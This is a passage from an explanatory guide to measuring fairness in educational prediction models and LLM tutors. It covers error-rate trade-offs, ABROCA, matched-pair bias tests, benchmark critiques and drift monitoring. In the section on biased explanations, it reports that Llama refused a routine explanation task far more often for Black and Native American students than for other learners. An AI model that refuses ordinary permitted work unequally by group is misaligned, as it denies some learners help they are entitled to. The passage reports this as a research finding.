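Chouldechova's identity shows why the example has equal error rates but unequal precision. Take a group of N students with base rate p. The model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. Wrong flags divided by right flags must also equal (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

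FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

This is 0.25 × 0.571 × 0.7 = 10% for group A and 0.667 × 0.214 × 0.7 = 10% for group B. The term p / (1 − p) is larger for group B because a larger share of its students will drop out. If precision is the same in both groups, the false-positive or false-negative rates must therefore differ. The only useful exception is a model that never flags a student wrongly.

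Chouldechova describes three ways to make the trade-off. In the table below, group A's results stay fixed and group B's change.

| What the college makes equal | Group B students wrongly flagged | Future dropouts missed in group B | Precision in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 82% |
| Precision and false-negative rate | 80 of 300 (27%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 64% |
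| Precision and false-positive rate | 30 of 300 (10%) | About 148 of 200 (74%) | 64% |

Equal precision is a poor goal here. To reach it, the college would have to send 50 more unnecessary flags to group B or miss about 88 more of its future dropouts. Chouldechova likewise suggests that unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases.

Her example was COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that the tool's precision was about the same for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence, so a tool with equal precision could not also have equal error rates.

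Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of flags. They considered three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group;
- future dropouts have the same average score in both groups;
- students who will finish have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of future dropouts and y the average score of students who will finish. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x). If future dropouts average 50% in both groups, the students who will finish must average 12.5% in group A and 33.3% in group B. When base rates differ, both averages can match across the groups only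 if x is 100% and y is 0%, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing the software with a committee would not avoid it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. If group B's base rate were 22% instead of 40%, the same error rates would give it a precision of 66%, only about 3 points above group A's. Few colleges would need to worry about a gap that small. Chouldechova also found that allowing even small differences in precision made a wide range of error rates possible. A vendor can't dismiss every disparity by saying that mathematicians have proved fairness impossible, because a model can still make more errors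 than it needs to.

### ABROCA and its behaviour in small samples

Error rates and precision depend on the cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of future dropouts a model flags against the share of other students it flags. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen future dropout has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who will finish. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

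Comparing the AUC of two groups can hide a difference. Suppose that when wrong flags are rare, the model catches an average of 6 percentage points more of group A's dropouts than of group B's, and that when wrong flags are common the advantage reverses. The curves cross, and the two differences can cancel out, leaving equal AUCs. Josh Gardner, Christopher Brooks and Ryan Baker introduced ABROCA in 2019 to detect this. It adds up the distance between the curves, whichever is higher:

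ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here ROC_A(x) is the share of group A's future dropouts that the model correctly flags when it wrongly flags a share x of the group's other students. In the example of crossing curves, ABROCA would be about 0.06. The student wants to know whether the model ranks people in her group as accurately as those in another group.

ABROCA does not show which group the model serves worse. It also includes cut-offs that no college would use, such as one that flags 90% of students. More seriously, it depends only on how the model ranks students within each group. A college that relied on ABROCA alone could miss a fault that added 20 points to every group B student's score. The model would flag many more of these students at a shared cut-off, but ABROCA would not change because their order within the group would stay the same.

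Chance also inflates ABROCA, since random differences between the curves add to the area whichever way they go. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that ranked two groups equally well, with an AUC of 0.8 for each, 1,000 times at each sample size. The true ABROCA was zero, but the median was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, as often happens with minority students or with dropout. When the AUCs truly differed widely, ABROCA was close to the difference between them. It is therefore least reliable when the AUCs are similar but the curves may cross, which is where it should be most useful.

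*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) offers a test for separating bias from chance. An analyst shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. If only 2% of the shuffled values exceed the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. In simulations with 1,000 test cases, the test reached the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases. With 1,500 students, the college in the example could easily miss a difference of 0.05, so a small ABROCA there would not show that the model was fair.

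### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Error rates, precision, calibration and ABROCA all compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so none of them would detect bias in that record, as in Baker and Hawn's example of school violence.

Suppose two groups have 500 pupils each, and 100 pupils in each group get into a fight during the year. Staff record 40 of the fighters in group A and 80 in group B. A model that predicts the records perfectly will flag exactly those pupils. Measured against the records, it has no false positives or false negatives, 100% precision and an ABROCA of zero, but it misses 60 fighters in group A and 20 in group B.

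The flag-rate ratio, 0.5, is the only one of these measures that would draw attention to the problem, because it does not use the recorded outcome. But it would also be 0.5 if pupils in group B really fought twice as often. To find out which is true, the school needs better evidence about the fights, such as an anonymous survey of pupils to compare with staff reports.

Chouldechova raises the same problem with her data on reoffending. American police solved fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, so some people recorded as law-abiding had probably reoffended without being caught. Grades have the same problem when marking, including automated scoring, is biased. Dropout data can also be wrong, even though dropout seems more objective, because some colleges cannot tell a student who left education from one who transferred.

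Some students have no recorded outcome. Aequitas, a European project on fairness in AI, examined data on school pupils in the Canary Islands. Some pupils missed the tests or did not complete the questionnaires, and they usually came from disadvantaged backgrounds. In each year group, about 20–40% of pupils had no information from their families. A model's error rates could be equal across groups among pupils with complete records and still be much higher for the others. A school should therefore report how many students in each group it left out of the comparison.

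### Matching the measure to the use

When a system flags students for help, missing a student who needs it usually does more harm than flagging one who doesn't. Aequitas reaches this conclusion for a proposed system that would offer pupils extra teaching. A college with such a system should first compare false-negative rates across student groups.

Wrong flags still do harm when help is scarce. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case of an adviser with 40 flagged students and a month to work through them. One is managing well, but the model flagged her largely because of her postal code, how she pays for college and the fact that her parents did not attend. She uses one of the adviser's appointments, and she sees the flag as a judgement that she doesn't belong. An international student who is struggling in his third language never appears on the list. Precision affects how many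 students like him an adviser has time to reach.

When a flag puts a student under suspicion, the false-positive rate matters most. Suppose 1,000 students from each of two groups take an exam, and 20 in each group cheat. The proctoring software catches 16 of the cheaters in each group, but it wrongly flags 5% of the honest students in one group (49 students) and 10% in the other (98 students). An equal opportunity measure would miss this difference because it compares only the share of cheaters caught, which is 80% in both groups.

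Because the base rate in this case is low, most flags are wrong even in the group with the lower error rate, where only 16 of 65 are right, a precision of 25%. A disciplinary panel that treated a flag as strong evidence would usually be wrong. If the software were equally inaccurate for both groups, it would pass a fairness comparison and still be unfit for deciding cases.

| Use | Compare first | Also check |
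|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom an adviser calls | False-negative rate | Precision, because appointments are limited |
| Flagging possible cheating | False-positive rate | Precision, before anyone treats a flag as evidence |
| Showing staff a percentage risk | Calibration | Whether scores vary enough within each group to be useful |
| Comparing models before choosing a cut-off | AUC and ABROCA | Error rates at the cut-offs the college might use |
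| Acting on records that may be biased | Flag rate | A separate source of evidence about the outcome |

A tool can move from one row to another without any change to its code. If a college starts using dropout scores to decide who may renew a scholarship, a high score no longer brings help. The comparison of missed students that justified buying the model then provides little information about the students who would lose money.

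### Who should set the thresholds

A college has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the model flags a student, and a tolerance, the largest difference between groups that it will accept. Vendors often supply a default cut-off, but the right one depends on how much the college can spend. Suppose a lower cut-off would let the model catch 85% of future dropouts in the example and wrongly flag 25% of other students. Flags would rise from 390 to 615, so advisers would contact 225 more students, of whom 60 would be future dropouts. The college, not the vendor's engineers, should decide whether reaching one more future dropout justifies nearly four extra calls, because the answer depends on its budget and priorities.

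Setting the tolerance also requires a value judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to resolve conflicts between definitions of fairness. Borchers proposes no minimum difference that should count as bias, because practitioners and policy-makers need to judge what is ethically or educationally meaningful. He suggests considering the cost of an intervention and whether a mistake does lasting harm.

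The college is the best body to make both decisions, since it controls the help or punishment that follows a flag and has to answer for the results. Its governors could ask the vendor for each group's error counts at several cut-offs, then consult advisers about their workload and students about the harm. A simple student vote would be a bad method, because group A has twice as many members as group B. The governors should set the tolerance before they see which model passes, or they may be tempted to choose a tolerance that the cheapest product meets.

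They should also state whether the tolerance is a ratio or a difference. False-positive rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point, but the second is double the first. With 10,000 honest students in each group, those rates mean 100 wrongful accusations in one group and 200 in the other. Converting the tolerance into numbers of students makes the harm harder to overlook.

Chouldechova notes that separate cut-offs for each group could equalise error rates. Separate cut-offs by race carry a high risk under Title VI, so an American college would usually have to improve the model, change the shared cut-off or choose another product.

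### Can one number be trusted?

Vendors can game any single target. Suppose another model catches 140 of the 200 future dropouts in group A but only 100 of the 200 in group B. The vendor could achieve equal opportunity by ignoring 40 of the students the model now catches in group A, without helping anyone in group B.

A target can mislead even when nobody means to cheat. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods for adjusting a model's results after the fact, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They simulated a college that buys its software from a vendor and cannot change the underlying model. The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them classified groups as disadvantaged based on their size, and so favoured groups that were already doing well. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served.

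The researchers call the result "fairness theatre": the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience persist or get worse. The study covers one college and simulated restrictions, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere. It does show that a vendor's report of a smaller gap is not enough, and that a college should ask which students gained a flag and which lost one.

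A buyer can guard against gaming by limiting the level of error in every group, as the reading specification does, as well as the gap between groups. This is a better defence than dropping numerical targets, which would let a vendor describe almost any result as fair. The college in the example could require the model to miss no more than 30% of future dropouts in either group. A vendor could meet that limit by flagging every student, so the college could also require at least 60% of the flags in each group to be correct. The model passes both tests, but it would fail if the vendor made its results worse for group A to close the gap, or added random flags to balance the totals.

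The college should publish the counts as well as the result. In this case, the model missed 60 future dropouts in each group and wrongly flagged 80 students in group A and 30 in group B. Students and advisers who disagree with the college's limits could then work out what the result would have been under different ones.

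## Testing language-model tutors and teacher assistants before release

Error rates and calibration depend on a recorded outcome, but when a language model tutors a child or comments on an essay, there is no single correct reply. If a pupil thinks 2 × 12 is 22, a tutor could tell her the answer, ask her to work out 2 × 10 first, or suggest she try again. None of these replies contains an error, but they leave her with different amounts of thinking to do.

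*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested several older ChatGPT models on college algebra. Working alone, the models got the right answer to 85.5% of the problems. As tutors, they gave high-quality support in 90% of conversations, but only 56.6% of conversations were free of errors. Teaching quality and accuracy are separate, so a tutor could have the same error rate for every group of students and still give one group answers while asking another useful questions.

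A matched-pair test can reveal this. Evaluators give a tool the same work or question twice, changing only a signal of the learner's group, and compare the responses. Knox wants districts to require this kind of test before they buy a tool.

### The steps of a matched-pair test

Suppose a district wants to know whether a physics tutor treats pupils differently when English is not their first language. The tester begins by fixing the task, so that each pair uses the same physics question, the same mistaken answer from the pupil and the same instructions to the tutor. The signal of the pupil's group can take three forms:

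- A stated group, such as "the pupil's first language is not English", is unambiguous, but teachers rarely describe pupils to a tutor this way.
- A name is more realistic, but it can suggest several things about a pupil at once.
- Dialect in the pupil's own messages is closest to normal use, but the tester has to rewrite the messages without changing the physics.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a way to generate test prompts in any dialect and continue the conversation over several turns. Its trial audit found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave lower-quality replies to prompts in minoritised English dialects, and that typing errors made the problem worse. Although Rufus is not a tutor, the finding about typing errors is relevant because pupils make many of them.

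One pair of replies proves little, because a language model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The tester needs many questions, preferably with several runs of each, and some pairs of identical prompts for comparison. If replies to identical prompts differ as much as replies to the two groups, the tester has found only the tutor's ordinary variation.

People or software then score the replies against a rubric written in advance. The rubric might cover whether the tutor noticed the mistake, gave away the answer, or left the pupil with a specific next step. The scorers should not know which group each reply was for.

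Both replies in a pair are about the same question, so the tester can subtract one score from the other without hard questions distorting the comparison. In this small example, the score is the share of the tutor's turns that asked a useful question.

| Question | English first language | Other first language | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | +40 | 4 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | +30 | 3 |
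| 3 | 50% | 70% | −20 | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | +10 | 1 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 8, and the one negative difference has a rank of 2. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven. A common measure of the effect is the rank-biserial correlation:

r = (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6

The value of r runs from −1 to 1, and an r of 0.1 means that the ranks split 55 to 45. It does not measure the size of the differences. If every difference in the table were a tenth as large, r would still be 0.6, so the tester should also report the average difference in percentage points. Four questions are far too few, since all four would favour the same group by luck one time in eight.

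A tester who compares many groups, subjects and behaviours also has to allow for false alarms. With 300 comparisons and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 15 would look significant even if the tutor treated everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which makes false alarms rare but can hide real differences. Less strict methods limit the expected share of reported differences that are false alarms.

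### Behaviour plans from teacher assistants

*AI Teacher Assistants*, by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, advises schools not to use AI to write behaviour plans, which set out how staff should respond to a pupil's disruptive behaviour. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes Common Sense Media's test of two tools that generate these plans, from MagicSchool and Google Gemini. The researchers submitted the same description of an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading, 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. They split each set evenly between male and female names.

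The plans for pupils with Black-coded names recommended more punitive measures. For Annie, Gemini suggested "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it suggested "immediate" responses, and reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan did not mention positive reinforcement. A teacher who read only Lakeesha's plan would probably see nothing wrong with it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the problem became apparent only across a large sample.

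Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the findings, but Google turned off the feature's shortcut in Google Classroom while it did more testing. MagicSchool also said it tells users not to enter pupils' names. The companies may have used different prompts or a newer model, or chance may have exaggerated the original difference. If every plan had a 50% chance of mentioning positive reinforcement, regardless of group, more than a third of tests with 50 plans per group would still show a gap of at least 10 percentage points.

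Chalkbeat gives examples from the plans but does not report how many in each group were harsher. Testers could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing every prompt and plan, with the date and model version.

### Explanations and writing feedback

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* tested explanations in two ways. In one task, a model chose among ready-made explanations of varying difficulty for a learner described by a single trait, such as "low-income". In the other, the model wrote the explanation and the researchers estimated its reading level. The main models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student the example of trading apples and oranges with a friend, and gave a high-income student the example of international business.

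Some biases contradicted stereotypes. When choosing between news articles, GPT-4o picked harder versions for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. Text that is too difficult could also harm learning. Llama refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for Black and Native American students, but in fewer than 20% for every other group. The researchers removed these refusals from the data, so the bias scores don't reflect this disparity, which may be the clearest in the study.

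The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of harm. The researchers divided each difference by the spread of results within its category, such as income or religion. Under the formula as written, a category with only two kinds of learner would get the same score whether the gap between them was a tenth of a school grade or five grades. So the finding that bias was greatest by income and disability is weak evidence that those learners were worst served.

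In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B for revision feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. They then submitted the same essays with an added sentence about the writer, such as "The student is Black / African American." For each description, they identified the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback.

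For writers identified as English learners, the models commented more on spelling, tense and vocabulary, and less on evidence and reasoning. Black students got more praise and more references to personal experience, while white students got more advice about argument and evidence. For students with a learning disability, the models recommended shorter, simpler sentences. The models more often wrote that they "loved" something in girls' essays.

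Labelling a writer as an English learner raised the share of that group's distinctive words in the feedback from 4.9% to 8.7%. Labelling a writer as Black raised the share of that group's distinctive words from 1.0% to 2.9%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback they counted them in. Choosing the words from half the essays and counting them in the other half would avoid this problem. The examples of feedback are still good evidence that the labels changed the advice.

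### Adapting to a learner or stereotyping her

A difference in a matched-pair test is not always a fault. Some children with learning disabilities may need shorter sentences, for example. The Hechinger Report notes that many educators think acknowledging students' identities can make them more engaged. Tan and colleagues accept that a tool that adapts its teaching may be better than one that ignores who the learner is, but they want developers to be explicit about the approach. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* leaves open the question of when a relatable teacher becomes a stereotyping one.

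A tester can get closer to an answer by varying the learner's need as well as the label. This table shows hypothetical averages for the number of grammar comments per essay.

| | No label | Labelled as an English learner |
|---|---|---|
| Essay with few grammar errors | 1 | 4 |
| Essay with many grammar errors | 6 | 7 |

The increase from 1 to 6 is adaptation to errors in the writing, whereas the increase from 1 to 4 is stereotyping, because the label alone adds three comments to an essay that hardly needs them. The tester should also count comments on argument and evidence, because the writer loses useful advice if those disappear when the grammar comments increase. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report that she feared Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

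Some needs do not show in a pupil's work. A child's education plan might call for short instructions, for example, and the school could give the tool that request instead of the label "learning disability", which covers many different needs. It is much harder to justify changing how much criticism an essay receives because of the pupil's race.

Teachers could review the feedback before pupils see it, as Mei Tan recommends. They would catch a comment that assumes a pupil has family duties because she is Hispanic. They would be less likely to notice when criticism is missing, and reviewing would remove much of the speed that makes AI feedback attractive.

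### Testing a commercial tutor

The tests by Tan and by Weissburg's team used general-purpose models, but a product adds its own instructions, lesson material and filters. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, examined LiveHint AI, a chat tutor from the American company Carnegie Learning. They wrote messages from simulated students and varied them by adding a statement such as "I am Spanish", switching from American to Indian English, or inserting slang and typing errors. Carnegie Learning gives its own account in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

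The underlying models tested in the tutor, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded differently to these changes. This is another reason to retest a tutor when its vendor replaces the model.

### EduFair-Bench and whole conversations

A tutor's choices build up over a conversation, which a test of single replies cannot capture. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, September 2026) compares whole conversations. It has 907 questions in mathematics and 500 each in physics and chemistry. Llama-3.1-8B plays a struggling, unmotivated pupil in eighth or ninth grade, and the conversation ends when the tutor reveals or confirms the answer, or after ten turns.

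The researchers gave the tutor one fact about the pupil at a time, from a list of nine: female or male; native-born or immigrant; English or another first language; and a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. In the main test, they did not give this fact to the model playing the pupil, so its messages could differ within a pair only by chance or in response to the tutor.

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each turn on whether the tutor:

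- recognised the pupil's mistake;
- gave away the answer;
- broke the problem into steps;
- left the pupil with something specific to do;
- corrected the mistake gently.

The researchers also counted turns, words and questions. Three education researchers scored 180 tutor turns to check the machine judge. Their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The judge sometimes gave a tutor credit for asking a question that the tutor then answered itself. Zhao and colleagues argue that this affects both groups equally and so cannot create a gap. That is true only if tutors answer their own questions equally often for both groups.

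The table averages the published values of r, ignoring their signs, across the five teaching behaviours. Each tutor has twelve possible combinations of subject and characteristic, and the researchers treat an r of 0.10 as large enough to matter.

| Tutor | Average gap, group stated | Combinations at 0.10 or more | Average gap, name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.067 | 1 of 12 | 0.112 |
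| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.113 | 7 of 12 | 0.090 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.095 | 6 of 12 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.115 | 6 of 12 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.115 | 5 of 12 | 0.108 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's capability is largely unrelated to its consistency across groups. Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider the weakest tutor, had the smallest gaps when the prompt stated the pupil's group, while the much larger DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini had some of the widest. But Llama is not consistent in general, since it had the largest average gap when a name was the only signal of the pupil's group. Zhao and colleagues also call Llama the smallest model, but Qwen and TutorRL are slightly smaller.

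TutorRL is a version of Qwen that its developers trained further by rewarding good teaching. This extra training narrowed some gaps and widened others. In physics, the gap in gentle correction fell from 0.294 to 0.163, but the gap in recognising mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The average gap by first language rose in all three subjects. In mathematics, for example, it rose from 0.069 to 0.144.

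The type of gap also varied by subject. In mathematics, the largest gaps were mainly in breaking problems into steps and giving the pupil a next task. In physics and chemistry, they were more often in recognising and correcting mistakes. The paper reports that language and immigration produced larger gaps than gender and family income. The averages across all tutors and subjects support this for first language (0.120) but not for immigration (0.097), which had a larger gap than gender (0.084) but a smaller one than income (0.102).

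### How far to trust the benchmark's numbers

To save money, the researchers tested GPT-5-mini on only about 30% of the questions. This makes its average gap look larger, because chance inflates an average of absolute gaps more when the sample is small, as it does ABROCA. Even if a tutor treated everyone alike, chance would produce an average gap of at least 0.07 on the 150 physics questions GPT-5-mini answered, compared with about 0.04 on all 500.

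The paper's 95% confidence intervals look wrong, so they may not reliably separate real gaps from chance. For one gender comparison in mathematics, DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini both have an r of 0.033 and an interval from −0.080 to 0.146, although DeepSeek answered 907 questions and GPT-5-mini only 272. GPT-5-mini's interval should be nearly twice as wide as DeepSeek's. Throughout these tables, the width of an interval depends on the size of r and not on the number of questions. Until the researchers explain or recalculate the intervals, the 56 results out of 300 whose intervals exclude zero should be treated only as gaps to investigate. The paper also does not correct for multiple testing across all 300 comparisons.

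The tables also don't show which group each gap favours. The largest value, −0.632, is for the difference in how often DeepSeek recognised physics mistakes made by pupils with different first languages. A vendor would need to know whether the tutor overlooked more mistakes by native English speakers or by other pupils. The researchers have released their data and code, so others can check.

A further experiment tried to separate the tutor's behaviour from the simulated pupil's. The researchers gave both models a gender, either the same or different. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap between girls and boys was larger when the genders differed. For Qwen in mathematics, the gap was 0.073 when they matched and 0.238 when they differed. Zhao and colleagues infer that the tutor's response to the gender label is a major source of bias.

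The comparison cannot establish that by itself. Suppose that telling the tutor "the student is female" adds 2 points to a score, while telling the pupil model "you are female" takes away 1. The gap is 1 point when the labels match and 3 when they differ. The gaps would be the same if the tutor's label took away 1 point and the pupil's added 2. A clearer test would keep the pupil's gender fixed and change only what the tutor is told. The main test does this for all four characteristics, so it is better evidence about tutors.

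### Names and simulated pupils

In the behaviour-plan test, the names Annie and Lakeesha may suggest different social classes as well as different races. A tester can separate the two effects by using many names for each group and choosing names of people with similar family backgrounds. If the gap then disappears, the tool was probably reacting to class. Poorer pupils would still get harsher plans, but the vendor would know what to fix. Zhao and colleagues used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so a reaction to "Wei" in particular would look like a reaction to Asian boys in general.

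Tan and colleagues also tested names alone and found smaller, less consistent effects than with stated descriptions. This suggests that tests with explicit labels may overstate the effects when a teacher simply pastes in an essay. The researchers point out that learning platforms already hold records of pupils' language status, disabilities and past grades, and may pass them to a model. Models can also infer a writer's background from the essay itself. A school can ask the vendor exactly what information the model receives, to find out whether it includes pupil records or only the essay.

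Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated pupils make different mistakes from real children, and differ in how long they persist and when they ask for help. But simulated pupils let a tester repeat a conversation with one detail changed, which is impossible with a child, and testing with them doesn't expose children to biased teaching. A tester could make the simulation more realistic by giving the tutor real pupils' messages, with permission, and asking for only the next reply. The final stage before release should still be a small, supervised trial with pupils from the groups for whom the test found gaps.

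### Would the differences affect learning?

None of these tests measured whether any pupils learned less. The threshold of 0.10 in EduFair-Bench comes from a guide to effect sizes in psychology, and no one has shown that pupils learn less from a tutor with a gap of that size. Many pupils may also use a tutor too little for its style to matter. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring program in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

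That argument is weaker for other uses. A behaviour plan can determine how staff treat a child for months, even if a teacher generated it in a minute. Small differences in feedback could also add up if the same tool comments on every essay a pupil writes. Vendors do not need proof of lost learning before they fix a tool that gives less useful criticism to Black writers, because no pupil benefits from the difference. Proof matters more when a fix would make teaching worse for others or remove support that some pupils need.

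A school that buys a tutor in December 2026 will probably get a newer model than any of these studies tested. Education Week (2026) reported in June that the writing-feedback study did not include ChatGPT 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark or Claude Opus 4.8. The newest tutor in EduFair-Bench is GPT-5-mini. Results from older models don't show whether a new one is biased, so the vendor should test the exact version it plans to release, with the product's own instructions in place. The GPT-5-mini part of the benchmark used about 101 million tokens, the small pieces of text that companies use to set charges for language models. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost about $200, so even a small vendor could afford to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

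## Monitoring a tool while learners are using it

A tool that passes every test before release can still become unfair afterward, because the learners change, teachers react to its output, and the vendor may replace the model. Monitoring means measuring the tool's effects on each group for as long as learners use it. EU law will require vendors of high-risk educational systems to do this, but a school needs its own plan to find out how its own pupils are faring.

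### A plan for the reading tutor

The plan should specify in advance what staff will record, who will read the results, and which results will start an inquiry. Otherwise, someone who sees an awkward number can easily dismiss it as too small to matter. The plan below is for the hypothetical reading tutor, and its numbers are illustrative. The district calculates each figure separately for every group in the tutor's specification.

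| Record | How often | Who reads it | What starts an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children the tutor keeps on the same book | Weekly | District analyst | A rate well outside the group's usual range |
| Share of those decisions that teachers overturn | Weekly | District analyst | More than 19% in any group |
| Complaints from pupils and families | Monthly | Literacy director | One credible report that the tutor rejects a dialect |
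| Minutes of use | Monthly | Head teachers | Regular use 10 points lower in one group than in another |
| Errors on a fixed set of recordings | Monthly, and after every model change | Analyst and vendor | A clear rise in any group |
| Share of ready children held back, according to trained listeners | Each term | Literacy director | More than 10% in any group |
| Gains on a separate reading test | Yearly | School board | Smaller gains in one group than in another |

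The log needs to record the date, the model version, the tutor's choice and the teacher's response for each decision. It must include both the children the tutor moved up and those it held back. Without both, the district could not calculate error rates, which was the problem in *Bridges*.

Once a year, the district publishes the counts behind each rate, the model versions it used, and the result of every inquiry. The results should include inquiries that found nothing wrong, so that outsiders can judge whether the district's triggers for an inquiry are too sensitive. The district leaves out any count so small that a reader could identify a child.

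### Early signals and later outcomes

Flag rates, staff overrides, complaints and usage data are available within days or weeks, but they are ambiguous. If teachers rarely overturn the tutor's decisions about dialect-B readers, the decisions may be right, or the teachers may have no time to listen to the recordings. Families who distrust the school may not bother to complain. To find out more, teachers could listen to a random sample of 20 recordings a week, including some from children who moved up.

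*FairCanary* (2021) presents a method for monitoring models that uses predictions as an early signal when true outcomes are late or unreliable. If the predictions for two groups start to diverge, the method treats this as an indication of unfairness. For example, a college's model might begin to predict a higher risk of dropout for international students but not for other students. The model could be at fault, but a rise in international students' fees could also have put more of them at risk. The divergence is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model is unfair.

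Outcomes are better evidence, but a college that judges its early warning system by six-year graduation rates will probably have replaced the model before the results arrive. It can look at earlier outcomes, such as whether students pass their first-term courses or return for a second year. Early outcomes can mislead if groups leave at different stages. If students who support their families often drop out in the third year, good first-year results are weak evidence that the system helps them.

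### Drift in the learners and the data

Drift is change over time in the learners, the data or the model that makes earlier test results unreliable. Statisticians distinguish three kinds. In covariate drift, the students' characteristics change, for example because more of them study part-time. In target drift, the share of students who drop out changes. In concept drift, the same characteristic comes to mean something different. For example, rarely logging in to the course website may be a sign of trouble one year but not the next, if lecturers have started emailing materials.

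A common measure of covariate drift is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the current share of students in each category, pᵢ, with the share when the developer trained the model, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the share of part-time students has risen from 50% to 70%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.2 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3 / 0.5), or 0.17. By a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is negligible and 0.25 or more is significant, so this drift is moderate. A college should also calculate the index within each group, because a large change in a small group barely affects the total.

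Two papers with the same lead author reach different conclusions about how drift affects fairness. In *When the Past != The Future*, Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that learning analytics models became more unfair in proportion to drift, and that covariate drift mattered more than target drift. They concluded that a fair model may not stay fair.

A later preprint, *Is it Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2024), used records from two science and technology courses at an Australian university, among other data. The researchers trained models on the earliest years and tested them on later ones, up to 2020. They measured how much more the data had drifted for one citizenship group than for the other. Neither the size nor the direction of this difference reliably predicted how unfair a model would become or which group it would harm. In one case, the difference in drift grew from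 0.15 before the pandemic to 0.20 in 2020, but the gap in error rates shrank from 0.07 to 0.05.

Drift could still occur alongside serious unfairness. In one course, the share of predicted failures that were correct differed between the groups by as much as 28 percentage points. The researchers call this measure negative predictive value because they count passing as the positive outcome. They also tested 22 models designed to be fair, and none stayed both fair and accurate across all the data. One was the least fair for a course before the pandemic and the fairest during it.

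The papers do not fully contradict each other, because the preprint measured the difference in drift between groups, not overall drift. The courses were also small, with 1,427 and 1,246 students over six years, so some of the changes in fairness may be due to chance. A sensible college would recalculate each group's error rates when a drift alarm goes off, and also on a fixed schedule, because a model can become less fair without setting off the alarm.

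A drop in performance after launch can have causes other than drift. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, followed Pythia, a service that predicts exam results at Siberian Federal University and shows its predictions as traffic lights. One of its models uses clicks and marks from the university's online courses. In tests on 2022 data, this model identified 99% of at-risk students, but only 58% in autumn 2023 and 69% in autumn 2024.

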